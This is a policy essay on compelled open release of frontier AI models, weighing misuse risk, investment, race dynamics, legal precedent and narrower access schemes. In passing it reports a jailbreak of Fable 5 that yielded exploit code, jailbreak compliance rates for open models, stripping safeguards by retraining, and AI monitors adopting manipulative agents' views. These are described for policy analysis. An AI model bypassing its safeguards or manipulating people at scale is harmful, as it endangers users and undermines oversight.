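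Persuasion can be helpful. An AI might talk someone into giving to a good charity or seeing a doctor, or correct a false belief. It is dangerous when someone uses it to deceive, or runs thousands of personal conversations at once to gain influence that no human campaign could afford. The experiments measured how well AI persuades people, but Hotz also needs to know whether another AI could protect them.

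There is very little evidence on how well advanced AI can protect people from fraud. Anthropic reports one encouraging case, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But banks already look for suspicious payments, and a single success that a developer chose to publicise is weak evidence of how often the model would fail.

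The Hugging Face investigation is less encouraging, because the AI that read the transcripts often adopted the agents' point of view. An AI guard that reads persuasive messages for its owner might have the same weakness.

A useful test would randomly give some people an AI guard, leave others without one, and expose both groups to the same persuasive AI. It would also have to include honest arguments, so that researchers could check whether people with a guard still changed their minds when they had good reason to. Otherwise, a guard could score perfectly by telling its owner to distrust everyone.

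False alarms could make even an accurate guard annoying. Suppose one message in a thousand is manipulative, and the guard catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of honest messages. It will raise about 21 false alarms for every manipulative message it catches. Its owner may soon ignore it or let it hide messages without asking. Letting it hide messages would give it a great deal of power over what its owner believes.

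Some protection doesn't need AI. Someone who gets an urgent call from a person claiming to be from his bank can hang up and ring the number on his card. But there is no similar check for a friendly and mostly truthful AI that spends six months nudging someone towards a political view.

Publishing weights would remove some obstacles to large persuasion campaigns. A company that hosts a model can notice an account holding thousands of similar conversations, and can add labels that help others recognise text or images as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues explain that nobody can enforce these labels once people run the weights themselves, which makes fake material harder to identify and trace. But a hosted model can already write persuasive messages that look like ordinary marketing or campaigning, so publishing weights would probably help attackers less with persuasion than it might with biology.

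If the strongest model became public today, people could use it both to manipulate others and to guard themselves against manipulation. That would address Hotz's worry about facing a stronger AI with a weaker one, although an attacker could still afford to run more copies. Hotz also admitted to Leahy that he couldn't make a loyal AI that nobody could exploit, and release wouldn't solve that problem. Forced release might give everyone a capable AI guard, but researchers haven't yet shown that the guard would work.

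### One set of weights

A developer that hosts its model can apply different rules in different fields. It can offer hacking tools to security teams it has vetted, block dangerous questions about biology, and let most people use the model freely for everything else. If it publishes the weights, it has to make one decision for all these uses, because the same weights contain the model's abilities in every field.

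Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release, a method called machine unlearning. If it worked reliably, a law could require developers to publish a version that was good at repairing software but couldn't help anyone make weapons. Petropoulos and colleagues report criticism that such methods either weaken useful abilities or can be bypassed, though they think it is too early to give up on them.

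If the abilities can't be reliably separated, a good result in one field can't cancel out a danger in another. Suppose publication would prevent 12 units of harm a year by helping people repair software and resist fraud, but would also create a yearly risk of a pandemic that causes 20,000 units of harm. If that risk is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 2 units a year and publication looks worthwhile, but if it is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 20 units and publication looks like a serious mistake. The existing evidence on biology is far too weak to tell these cases apart.

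A fixed delay before release has a similar problem. Defenders might need six months to repair the most important software and ten years to prepare for an engineered disease. A six-month delay would then be long enough for software but would leave people exposed to engineered diseases, while a ten-year delay would do almost nothing to stop one company from getting far ahead.

Requiring developers to publish only their training methods would not separate the fields either, because general methods that make a model better at programming may also make it better at biology or persuasion.

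A legislature could exempt any model that seemed too dangerous in at least one field. Tse and colleagues adopt separate limits for hacking, biology, persuasion and loss of control, and these would be a sensible basis for the exemption. But a more capable model is more likely to exceed at least one limit, so the exemption could cover the strongest models, which supporters of the duty wanted to force developers to release.

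## What compulsion would do to investment, competition and compliance

A duty to publish would affect developers well before they have a model to release, when they decide whether to train one, where to do it and how much of the work to document. A developer that publishes voluntarily already has a model and can decide whether giving it away suits its business. Under a duty to publish, the model that the public expected to receive might never be trained, or might be kept inside a company or a military laboratory.

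### What a published model can earn

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and stays useful for 18 months. After running costs, the developer earns $250 million a month until rivals match the model, which normally takes six months, and $50 million a month after that.

| When the developer must publish | Earnings over 18 months | Result after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $2.1 billion | $0.1 billion profit |
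| Six months after launch | $2.1 billion | $0.1 billion profit |
| Three months after launch | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |
| At launch | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion loss |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the deadline matters. This developer loses almost nothing if it must release the model only when rivals would have caught up anyway, but having to release it at launch makes the model a bad investment. If a rival that trained nothing can also earn $50 million a month from the published copy, it makes $900 million without spending the $2 billion, so each company would prefer to let another one pay for the training.

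In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thinks progress probably speeds up when one laboratory gives away its research, because the others can still profit from their secrets. A rule requiring every laboratory to be open would take that profit away from all of them. In the short term, existing methods would spread faster, because software costs almost nothing to copy. In the long term, companies might invest less in finding new ones, and Bostrom can't say whether progress would speed up or slow down overall.

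He lists several reasons why companies would still do research. Copying a published idea takes time and effort, so its inventor can use it for a short period before competitors do. Companies that do their own research are better at understanding other people's. Good researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads. For example, a software firm may give away a program and sell support for it.

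In AI, hardware is probably the most valuable asset of this kind. Moonshot charges for access to Kimi K3 even though anyone can download the weights, and a cloud company can earn money from running any popular model, whoever trained it. A duty to publish would therefore hurt a laboratory that rents its chips more than it would hurt Google, which has plenty of its own. This is a problem for people who support forced release as a way to spread power.

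Openness would also save some money. Several laboratories may now be paying to discover the same technique, and publishing methods would prevent that duplication. Bostrom thinks the public could still be better off if a rule slowed progress slightly, since people would get existing technology more cheaply. If the rule slowed progress a lot, he expects the loss to be much larger than that gain.

### Whether slower progress would be safer

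Leahy wanted a ceiling on training runs, so he might welcome a law that made the largest ones unprofitable. Bostrom argues that faster development leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that more openness would speed up other research more than safety research, much of which is already shared. If a duty to publish reduced investment enough to slow everything down, safety researchers might have longer to prepare. But sales revenue also pays those researchers' salaries, and a company losing money on its models may cut research that brings in no customers.

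Delay has drawbacks as well. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a short delay matters to someone who cares mainly about people alive now and expects advanced AI to save lives. Advanced AI might also help prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much less about a few years' delay and much more about whether the technology arrives safely.

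A duty to publish is also a clumsy way to slow AI down, because it discourages only the training runs that have to earn back their cost from customers. Governments and companies with other uses for a frontier model could carry on, whereas a compute ceiling stops every large training run it covers.

### Where frontier work would go

A duty that applied only at launch would encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves. They could make money by using the models to write software, design drugs or trade shares. The public would then lose even the hosted access it has now. Applying the duty at the end of training might not help, because developers go on refining a model for months and could describe every version as unfinished.

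Developers could also avoid a rule that covers only the "most capable" model by staying in second place. If only the leading developer has to publish, the company in second place can combine the leader's methods with its own secrets and share nothing until it takes the lead, so being second might become the more attractive position. A fixed threshold would cover both companies, but some developers would stop just below it, and legislators would have to keep raising it as models improved.

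Developers could also move abroad, since weights are easy to transfer and researchers can relocate. Bostrom makes a similar point about laws that might one day protect digital workers, arguing that software can move to a friendlier country more easily than human workers can and that its services depend little on where it runs. However, data centres can't move, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States would be harder to leave than a small country. A government could apply the duty to everyone who sells AI to its citizens, wherever they trained it, but some developers might stop selling there. No country has tried this, so nobody knows how many would leave.

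If only one country passed the law, developers elsewhere would receive its companies' methods and could keep their own secret. An American law, for example, would give American laboratories' methods to Chinese ones. That might reassure people who fear American dominance, but it would make the law very hard to pass in Congress.

States are the other likely developers of frontier models, because they can pay for a model that never makes a profit. In Bostrom's analysis of nationalisation, publishing code and methods makes development more widespread and leaves a government less to seize, but publishing how capable each project is lets the government see exactly when and where to step in. A law that required both, while making private training unprofitable, could leave a secret government project as the only one that didn't have to release its work.

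### A closer race

Developers that stayed and obeyed the law would differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them would be near the front. Bostrom sees two dangers in this. First, a developer might, for example, finish a powerful system but need another six months to make it controllable. It could do that work with a lead of a year, but with a lead of a few weeks, doing so would let a less careful rival go first. Second, the safe version of a system might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the slower version for a while, but doing so in a close race would probably mean losing. With more competitors, getting all of them to agree to wait would also be harder.

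As Hotz wanted, openness would also make it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits. Bostrom thinks its effect on who ends up in control depends on what is limiting AI progress. If the limit is hardware, sharing algorithms shifts power towards those who own the computers, which favours existing governments and wealthy companies. If AI needs only one last software discovery, sharing everything else gives small groups a better chance of making it.

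Suppose a laboratory of 100 researchers competes with ten separate teams of ten. In a closed field, each group has to make every discovery itself, and Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to rise faster than its size. If it rises with the square of its size, the laboratory wins about 91% of the time. In an open field, where the winner adds a single insight to what everyone knows, the chance might be proportional to size, and the laboratory would win half the time. Forced release could therefore help a garage inventor, but it could also make Google's data centres more important.

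Bostrom tentatively concluded that, for someone trying to minimise the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, the closer race is a reason against openness about science and code. Leading companies published far more when he wrote than they do now. He thought early openness did less harm because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. He also supported sharing safety techniques at every stage, as long as this didn't reveal too much else.

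Yet he identifies a weakness in voluntary openness that supports the case for a legal duty. Developers have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. But a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share, and a law would be harder to back out of.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how the closeness of a race affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

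A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number *e* is the teams' "enmity". When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the next one by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also what winning would be worth. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays behind only if this is at least as much, which limits the leader's safety to:

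*s* = Δ / *e*

If the lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (*e*), the leader can be completely safe. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

Forced release would reduce the leading developer's lead, but it might also reduce the enmity between developers, because the losers would receive part of the prize. If success is worth *v* to the winner and *u* to a loser, the enmity is 1 − *u*/*v*. If the law changed *v* from 10 to 7 and *u* from 4 to 6, for example, the enmity would fall from 0.6 to about 0.14. The net effect depends on how much of the lead remains.

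| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| After the law, with a third of the lead left | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 30% |
| After the law, with a sixth of the lead left | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 65% |

With these invented values, the law makes the leader more careful if it removes less than about three quarters of the lead, and less careful if it removes more. If it made the teams exactly equal, the leader would take no precautions unless the enmity had fallen to zero. Hotz wanted power to be as balanced as possible, which in this model is the most dangerous arrangement for teams that still care who wins. Differences in hardware would probably keep forced release from making the teams equal.

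Publication will reduce the enmity between developers only if it lets them share the benefits of winning. Rivals can share the profits of a chatbot once they have its weights. But if the first very powerful system puts its owner far ahead within weeks, publishing it three months later gives the losers little. Earlier releases would already have brought the teams close together in capability, and they would still have every reason to win, so they would take the greatest risks.

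More teams also increase the risk of disaster. If the enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for five teams to about 67%. Knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk too. With two teams, the chance is only 50% if neither knows its own capability or the other's. Publishing methods would make such ignorance impossible, although companies already advertise their test scores.

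These percentages are not forecasts. The model fixes each team's capability in advance, so it leaves out the law's effect on investment. It also assumes a single winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can learn from smaller failures. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology, building trust and merging projects as ways to reduce enmity, but a court order to share technology with a rival may not make a company less hostile to it.

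### The Bell decree

The best-studied case of a company having to share its technology is the US government's 1956 settlement with the Bell System. Bell, which belonged to AT&T, ran most of the country's telephones, and its factories made over 90% of the equipment. The government sued in 1949 to split off the manufacturing business. Under the settlement, Bell kept its factories but had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who applied, and to stay out of other industries.

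Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation. Their 2017 working paper measures this by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. It compares Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that inventors had previously cited equally often. In the first five years, the settlement increased citations of Bell's patents by 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and large, old companies only about 6% more.

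This is encouraging for forced release, since small newcomers benefited most. But none of the increase came from the telecommunications industry, where the government had been trying to create competition. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Bell's factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. An AI start-up that received a leading laboratory's methods but couldn't get enough chips would have a similar problem.

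The settlement is also weak evidence of how a permanent duty would affect investment. The free licences covered inventions that Bell had already made, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. Forced release would reduce the reward for developers' future work. Bell's own follow-on research fell only slightly, which Watzinger and colleagues think is most likely because it was a monopoly whose profits the government regulated. They expected no loss of incentive in other industries, because the free licensing applied only to Bell, which didn't compete in them.

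Patents also differ from training know-how because they are published. Engineers could already read Bell's patents and needed only permission to use them, which before the settlement meant negotiating with Bell and usually paying it between 1% and 6% of sales. Frontier developers keep their methods secret, and some of what their engineers know has never been written down.

Some other American settlements did cover unpublished knowledge. In a case the government brought in 1956 over electrical resistance products, one *Final Judgment* required H. K. Porter to supply know-how to actual or potential manufacturers, and another required two of its competitors to give technical information to companies that licensed their patents. The settlement in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric & Manufacturing Company* (1953) also covered technical information. So a court can order a company to explain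 how it makes something. But these orders required disclosure to particular manufacturers, who could complain if the explanation was incomplete, rather than to the public.

The companies had also agreed to these terms. AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing to avoid losing its factories. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), a later ruling on the Bell settlement, notes that the court took no testimony and decided no question of fact or law. A government that wanted every frontier developer to publish would face companies that had broken no law and had little reason to settle.

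### Musk's suit against OpenAI

In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California state court to try to force the company to be open. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had given it $38 million. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, among other things.

Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology public, and to stop its executives and Microsoft from profiting from them (Michigan Public, 2024). He also asked it to decide whether GPT-4 counted as artificial general intelligence, which could have affected Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract*, 2024). A few months later he moved the dispute to a federal court.

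Musk's case against OpenAI ended in May 2026 without a decision on whether the company had a duty to be open. After three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, which must be brought within three years, and unjust enrichment, which must be brought within two, Free Press Journal reports. Musk said he would appeal.

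Even a complete victory for Musk would have done little for forced release in general, because he relied on promises that he said OpenAI had made to him. The same argument wouldn't work against a company that never promised to be open. The case does support Bostrom's doubts about voluntary commitments, because Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, spent two years and a great deal of money trying to enforce one and never got a ruling on it.

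### How a regulator would check

A regulator could check fairly easily whether the published weights were those of the model the company sells. It could run them, send the same questions to the company's paid service and compare the answers. Inspectors would need to switch off any system prompt, search tools and filters the service may add, but they would soon notice if the company had published a much weaker model instead.

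Training methods are far harder to check. The obvious test is to train a model using the published methods and see whether it is equally good, but for a frontier model that could cost billions. A smaller trial would be cheaper but would miss methods that help only in large training runs.

Mertens and colleagues found that a single company's models vary widely in efficiency, so even a full-scale trial might not reveal a missing method. If the regulator's copy needed twice as much compute as the original, the developer might have hidden something, or the regulator's engineers might have been unlucky or inexperienced.

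Inspectors would learn more inside the company. They could compare the published code with the version that ran on the chips, check the records of each training run against electricity and hardware use, and question engineers under oath. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026), another version of Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's law review article, recommends stronger protection for employees who report risky decisions, and similar protection could help expose hidden methods. But companies might respond by writing less down or burying the important method in millions of pages of logs.

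The penalty for hiding a secret would have to be very large. If a secret is worth $1 billion and the developer has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make hiding it unprofitable on average.

Developers that tried to obey would face legal trouble over their training data. It almost always includes copyrighted work, and Nobel and colleagues warn that describing data sources and methods openly creates "a roadmap for infringement litigation". Publishing the data itself could infringe copyright again, and might spread private or illegal material. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in one widely used open dataset. A legislature would have to change copyright law or exempt much of the data from release. With that exemption, nobody could rebuild the model exactly.

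### Property and compensation

American developers would almost certainly challenge the law in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the government secret data in order to sell pesticides. The Court ruled that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted it later, knowing that the government might disclose it.

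A duty that covered only future models would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered existing models, because developers would know the terms before they started training. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for property. Developers would argue that the same reasoning applies to AI, and the government would argue that permission to sell AI is a special benefit, like permission to sell pesticides.

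Developers might also argue that forced release violates their freedom of speech. Nobel and colleagues note that American courts have treated source code as protected speech, though it is unsettled whether weights count. They discuss this as an obstacle to restricting publication, but the Constitution also limits the government's power to compel speech.

If the courts required compensation, the cost could be very large, because publishing a model destroys the value of keeping it secret. The developer in the first example would need $1.1 billion to break even on a model it had to publish at launch. Paying that would restore the developer's incentive to train the model, but officials would have to estimate what the model could have earned if it had stayed secret, mostly from the developer's own figures.

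## Narrower ways to widen access

No country or American state seems to require developers to publish their frontier models or training methods. Lawmakers have mostly asked for safety information, and during 2026 several proposed giving governments more power to stop a release. Other proposals stop short of forced open-source release and would have developers share less than the full model, share it later, or share it with fewer people.

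### The law in late 2026

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under the law companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. A developer can meet these duties without giving anyone its model's weights.

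Congress has moved towards stronger controls. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic representative was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements could cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which a duty to publish at launch would miss.

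Other politicians want more open models but would encourage companies to release them rather than force them to. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models, passed a House subcommittee in September, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans. A congressional report in November also recommended building up an American open-weight industry, largely because American companies had come to rely on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's finding that in August 60% of American traffic through one popular routing service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

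The industry has asked mainly for freedom to publish. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared datasets, testing tools and computing time. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter accepts that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

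The signatories include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed, but they could sign without giving anything up because the letter doesn't call for mandatory release. Anthropic isn't a signatory, but it also opposes a blanket ban on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

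### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted security partners. Three days later the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

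The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

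If Anthropic had been forced to publish the weights at launch, the order three days later would have come too late. Publication would also have let anyone turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5 by removing its safeguards, because the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The episode also suggests that the current American government would be unlikely to support forced release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the government told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any foreign person, and applied this even to people using the models over the internet. Publishing the weights would make them available to every foreign person at once.

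But Hotz could cite the same events. Officials took a model away from all its users in one evening, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded. Some European lawmakers called the officials' power a "kill switch".

### What each alternative hands over

The table compares six narrower measures by how far they would reduce the leading developers' advantage and what risk they would leave.

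| Measure | What developers hand over | Who gets it, and when | Effect on the leaders' advantage | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection in return for open weights | Weights of a capable model | Everyone, on a schedule, if the model passes an independent evaluation | Small, unless releases are frequent and close to the frontier | Evaluators may clear a model that turns out to be dangerous |
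| Regulated source | Code and methods | Organisations that meet set standards, possibly while work continues | Large among members, none for outsiders | Leaks, and a powerful club |
| Tiered release | Anything from monitored use to full weights | Vetted people or everyone, depending on assessed risk | Small for the strongest models | Wrong assessments, and leaks from vetted users |
| Delayed release | Weights, methods or both | Everyone, after a set time or event | Small if others would have caught up first | Defences may still be unready |
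| Hosted access | Use of the model, but no copy | Chosen researchers and defenders, often before the public | Almost none | The host or a government can withdraw access |
| Safety methods alone | Tests, safeguards and monitoring techniques | Other developers or everyone | Almost none | Power stays concentrated |

### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

The leading laboratories want to cooperate against theft and distillation. But according to an article in Just Security, competition law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security. The laboratories have therefore asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect such cooperation from antitrust claims.

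The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes that companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in return for the safe harbour's legal protection. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Because companies could refuse, the proposal would probably raise fewer problems over compensation than a duty imposed on everyone. But a company with a large lead might refuse because its secrets were worth more to it than the legal protection.

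The released models would have to beat Chinese open models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten existing companies' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes some models could meet all three conditions, though perhaps not many. A model can beat the best Chinese open model and still be well behind the best closed one, so the bargain could achieve its aims without giving Hotz the near-equality he wanted.

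The release schedule matters as much as the quality of each model. If each model is three months behind the frontier when it is released, the gap grows to 15 months before the next release on a yearly schedule, but never exceeds six months on a quarterly one. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so a yearly schedule would often leave the American releases behind what people could already download.

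The bargain might even lengthen the leaders' advantage, because it would help them act together against distillation, one way other developers may be catching up. Any gain from scheduled releases would have to outweigh that.

This approach limits misuse better because evaluators can hold a model back. Models released this way could also replace some less secure ones. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any DeepSeek model. Such resistance may discourage casual criminals, but determined ones can remove it by retraining the weights.

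### Sharing inside a licensed group

A scheme called regulated source would make developers share their code and other know-how, but only with organisations approved by a public body. The body would publish standards of conduct, and any organisation that met them could join. Supporters of the scheme hope that sharing would discourage racing, because members would gain less by moving ahead alone.

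The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. It has no general power to make private companies hand over their technology, so the AI body would need stronger powers.

In the earlier example with developers A and B and a hundred small actors, if A shares its methods only with B, A's lead over B falls from 100-fold to 10-fold, the same as after a public release. The small actors stay at 20 units of effective compute each, so only A and B are above the harm threshold, compared with all 102 actors after a public release. But A and B together have 85% of all effective compute, compared with about 35% after a public release.

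Regulated source therefore meets Leahy's condition of equal software among the largest developers without giving their methods to everyone else. A government could combine it with a cap on each member's share of compute, and the group would be small enough to inspect. Hotz would probably object that the people he fears would be sharing their methods only with each other, and he would be excluded unless he could afford to meet the group's standards.

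The group might not keep its secrets either. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each member independently had a 3% chance of a serious leak every year. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 14% with five members and 46% with twenty. Each new member reduces concentration but also adds another place to steal from. Members would also be closer in ability, which can lead them to take less care when racing each other. The public body could offset this by requiring the same precautions from all of them, as long as it could tell whether they complied.

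### Matching openness to risk

Özcan and colleagues propose assessing what each model could do before deciding how open it should be. Most models could remain openly available. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value might go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could use the model without copying its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

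Developers need a common standard because one developer's caution achieves little when another publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as potentially helpful to weapons makers while DeepSeek offered open weights for a model with higher overall benchmark scores. The benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the scores don't prove that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous. But the example suggests that two companies can make very different decisions about similar models.

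Tse and colleagues suggest considering a model's abilities along with where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Under this approach, a model could move to a more open tier as defences improved. A regulator could never reverse that move, so it should first wait for evidence that the defences worked.

Some developers may adopt tiers voluntarily. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has published a plan to start with a monitored service and widen access towards full open weights as the evidence allows.

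Tiers address Leahy's concern about misuse better than Hotz's concern about power, because the strongest models would be the most likely to fail the assessment. Verified downloads also depend on every recipient keeping the file safe. Unlike a leak from a medical database, which harms the patients in it, a leaked model could help someone harm people who had nothing to do with the research.

A delayed release is simpler to enforce, because a court can check a date more easily than a risk assessment. But it still ends in permanent publication, and no single delay allows the right amount of time for both repairing software and developing vaccines. A law could instead require release once open models had reached a similar level of ability. Each release would then add little risk and cost the developer little, but it would hardly reduce the developer's lead. The public would gain a wider choice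 of models, and researchers could study how a formerly leading system worked.

Both approaches require someone to test models before release, and current arrangements for this are weak. The White House has set up a voluntary review of frontier models, but it covers only closed ones, according to Tech Brew. An August article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should also cover open-weight models, since their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks too. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) adds that legal duties should reflect what each developer knows and controls. For an open-weight developer, those duties would mostly involve testing before publication.

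### Use without a copy

A developer can give defenders hosted access to a strong model while keeping the weights and the ability to cut off misuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer could also let approved researchers record the model's internal activity or fine-tune a private copy on its servers, which would meet much of the demand for outside scrutiny.

Governments could provide some of this. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill that would have two federal agencies work with national laboratories and companies to build centres for testing AI security. Researchers there might not have to depend on the goodwill of the company whose model they criticise.

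However, the developer would keep almost all of its lead. Defenders could use the model but wouldn't learn how to build the next one, and the developer would learn from how they used it.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that controlling access doesn't keep the ability from spreading for long. Within weeks of Mythos's announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results on the same software using older open-weight models, several of them working in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI said that its system of coordinated models matched Mythos and Fable. If these claims are right, restricting one model gave defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic had hoped.

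This is decent evidence about finding software flaws but weaker evidence about the most dangerous uses. Searching code that Mythos has already shown to contain serious flaws is easier than choosing where to look. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, and open models still trailed the best closed ones on AISI's longer simulated attacks. Access controls can delay some attackers even if they don't stop them all, which helps if defenders use the extra time.

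### Sharing safety methods alone

Developers could publish how they test models, filter dangerous requests and detect misuse, while keeping secret the methods that make models more capable. A less experienced company could then take better precautions without getting a stronger model. This might help in a close race, because a developer would lose less of its lead if precautions took fewer resources.

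After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scale would give companies and officials a better basis for deciding whether a jailbreak justified switching a model off.

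Competition law may also obstruct this kind of sharing. An article in Lawfare notes that an earlier collaboration between companies covered only models already released to the public, perhaps because the companies feared closer scrutiny from regulators. A narrow exemption for safety research could help without protecting companies that fix prices or divide up the market.

Safety and capability are hard to separate, though. Training a model on people's preferences makes it less likely to give harmful answers and also much more useful, so a developer might call a valuable method a trade secret rather than a safety technique. Publishing the exact design of a filter could help attackers evade it. Even a perfect exchange of safety methods would leave the strongest models with the same few owners, so it wouldn't resolve Hotz's objection.

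### Who controls access

Every measure in the table except a fixed delay or an exchange of safety methods needs someone to approve users, organisations or models. Whoever does this gains power, and may favour friends or protect companies that are already large. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to benefit from tougher scrutiny of open models. It quotes critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, who call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves.

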